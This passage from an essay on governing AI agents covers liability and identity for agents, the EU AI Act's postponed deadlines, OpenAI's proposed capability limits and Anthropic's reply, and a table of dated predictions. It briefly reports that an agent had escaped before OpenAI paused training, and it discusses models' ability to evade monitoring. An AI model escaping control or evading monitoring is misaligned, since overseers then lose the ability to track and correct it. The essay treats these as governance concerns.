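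Liability could have a similar effect if the people who profit from agents had to pay for the damage. Courts would first need to know whose agent caused it. Arbel and colleagues call the link between an agent's action and a responsible person *thin identity*, and compare it to the checks banks make on their customers. They propose a new kind of company, owned by people but run by AI systems, which would have to attach its own digital certificate to every contract or payment. Anyone harmed could then sue the company and trace its owners.

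Arbel and colleagues argue that the law should require such companies because voluntary adoption will not be enough. This seems right, because the people most likely to cause harm have the least reason to register. For the same reason, liability is unlikely to lead to agents being identified early. Legislators would have to pass the law before developers released the agents it covers, and many of those agents are already in use.

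### The European Union postpones its deadline

The EU's AI Act is the clearest attempt to require controls by law before AI systems are released. Developers must ensure that *high-risk* AI systems keep logs and allow human oversight before putting them on the market. The high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

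The duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI in products such as medical devices and machinery got an extra year, until 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the EU had separated it from a larger package of laws and rushed it through to meet that deadline.

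The National Law Review warns against treating the postponement as a general pause, and other parts of the Act do apply. Not all critics of the postponement want faster regulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the EU gave itself more time without fixing them.

The delay gives companies another 16 months to release agents that screen job applicants without meeting these duties. An ordinary email agent like Jane's would probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the European Commission proposed the law in 2021 and that it will take full effect in 2028. ChatGPT plugins appeared in 2023, two years after the proposal and five years before the law takes full effect.

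### Limits that depend on safeguards

AI companies could also promise not to build more capable systems until their controls are ready. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far *superintelligence*, AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

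The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do, so this control would have to come before the capability. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not set the first limit. It also leaves open who would check that companies comply and what would happen if one did not. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) concluded that the proposal amounted to having no limits.

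OpenAI suggested measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text first, then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as solving problems and writing code. The score comes from the first stage.

Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own results and offered to work on shared measures, but thought that this score had three drawbacks as a limit:

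- It misses what a model learns in the second stage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same result on text, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable overall, so a limit based on this score would have stopped the weaker model first.
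- Developers could cheat. They could change the training so that the score got worse without making the finished model any weaker.
- Companies might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in ways people did not intend.

Kaplan suggested also tracking the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most relevant to oversight, because a log is of little use if the agent can avoid it.

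His figures also show why a new interface is a poor sign of a new capability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost identical text scores but differed widely on another measure. A company that tracked only the text score would have had no reason to review o1's permissions.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI would accept a delay. In September it paused training of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost". But the pause came after an agent had escaped, so it fits the sequence of capability, panic and governance better than a rule that puts safeguards first. A promise with no number or outside checker is also easy to postpone. Mozilla repeatedly delayed its deadline for signed extensions even though it had published exact dates.

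### What would show these predictions wrong

The predictions need deadlines, because otherwise their defenders could always say the missing control was about to arrive. The table sets most deadlines at the end of 2027, which leaves time for the next two planned versions of MCP. "Prominent agents" means a group chosen the same way as the 30 agents from 2025.

| Prediction | It is wrong if | Date |
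|---|---|---|
| Coarse permissions will be early in large developers' agents | Two or more large developers release an agent for unattended work with no default limits on its actions | 31 December 2027 |
| Developers will relax those limits after release | No large developer has reduced the default approvals in an existing agent | 31 December 2027 |
| Identity will be late | At least half of prominent agents show websites, by default, a verifiable link to a responsible person or company | 31 December 2027 |
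| Full revocation will be late | At least half of prominent agents let users stop an agent, its helpers and all its tokens across different companies with one command | 31 December 2027 |
| Monitoring will arrive sooner than identity | More prominent agents have a verifiable identity than a detailed record of their actions | 31 December 2027 |
| EU law will not make logging and oversight early for most agents | The EU brings its deadline forward, or extends the duties to agents in general before they apply | 2 December 2027 |
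| Conditional limits will remain too vague to enforce | Two leading AI companies adopt the same numerical limit and let an outside body check it | 30 November 2027 |

The three broader expectations could also prove wrong. The sequence in the O'Reilly piece would be wrong for the next step in autonomy if agents that hire other companies' agents came with all four controls on by default. Haidar's optimism would be hard to defend if, before the end of 2027, agents using their owners' identities caused a theft that affected hundreds of organizations, as Salesloft's did, while there was still no common way to prove delegation. The case for building ahead would look weak if companies had working permission frameworks by 2 August 2028, the last of the EU's postponed deadlines, but still released new agents with those frameworks turned off.
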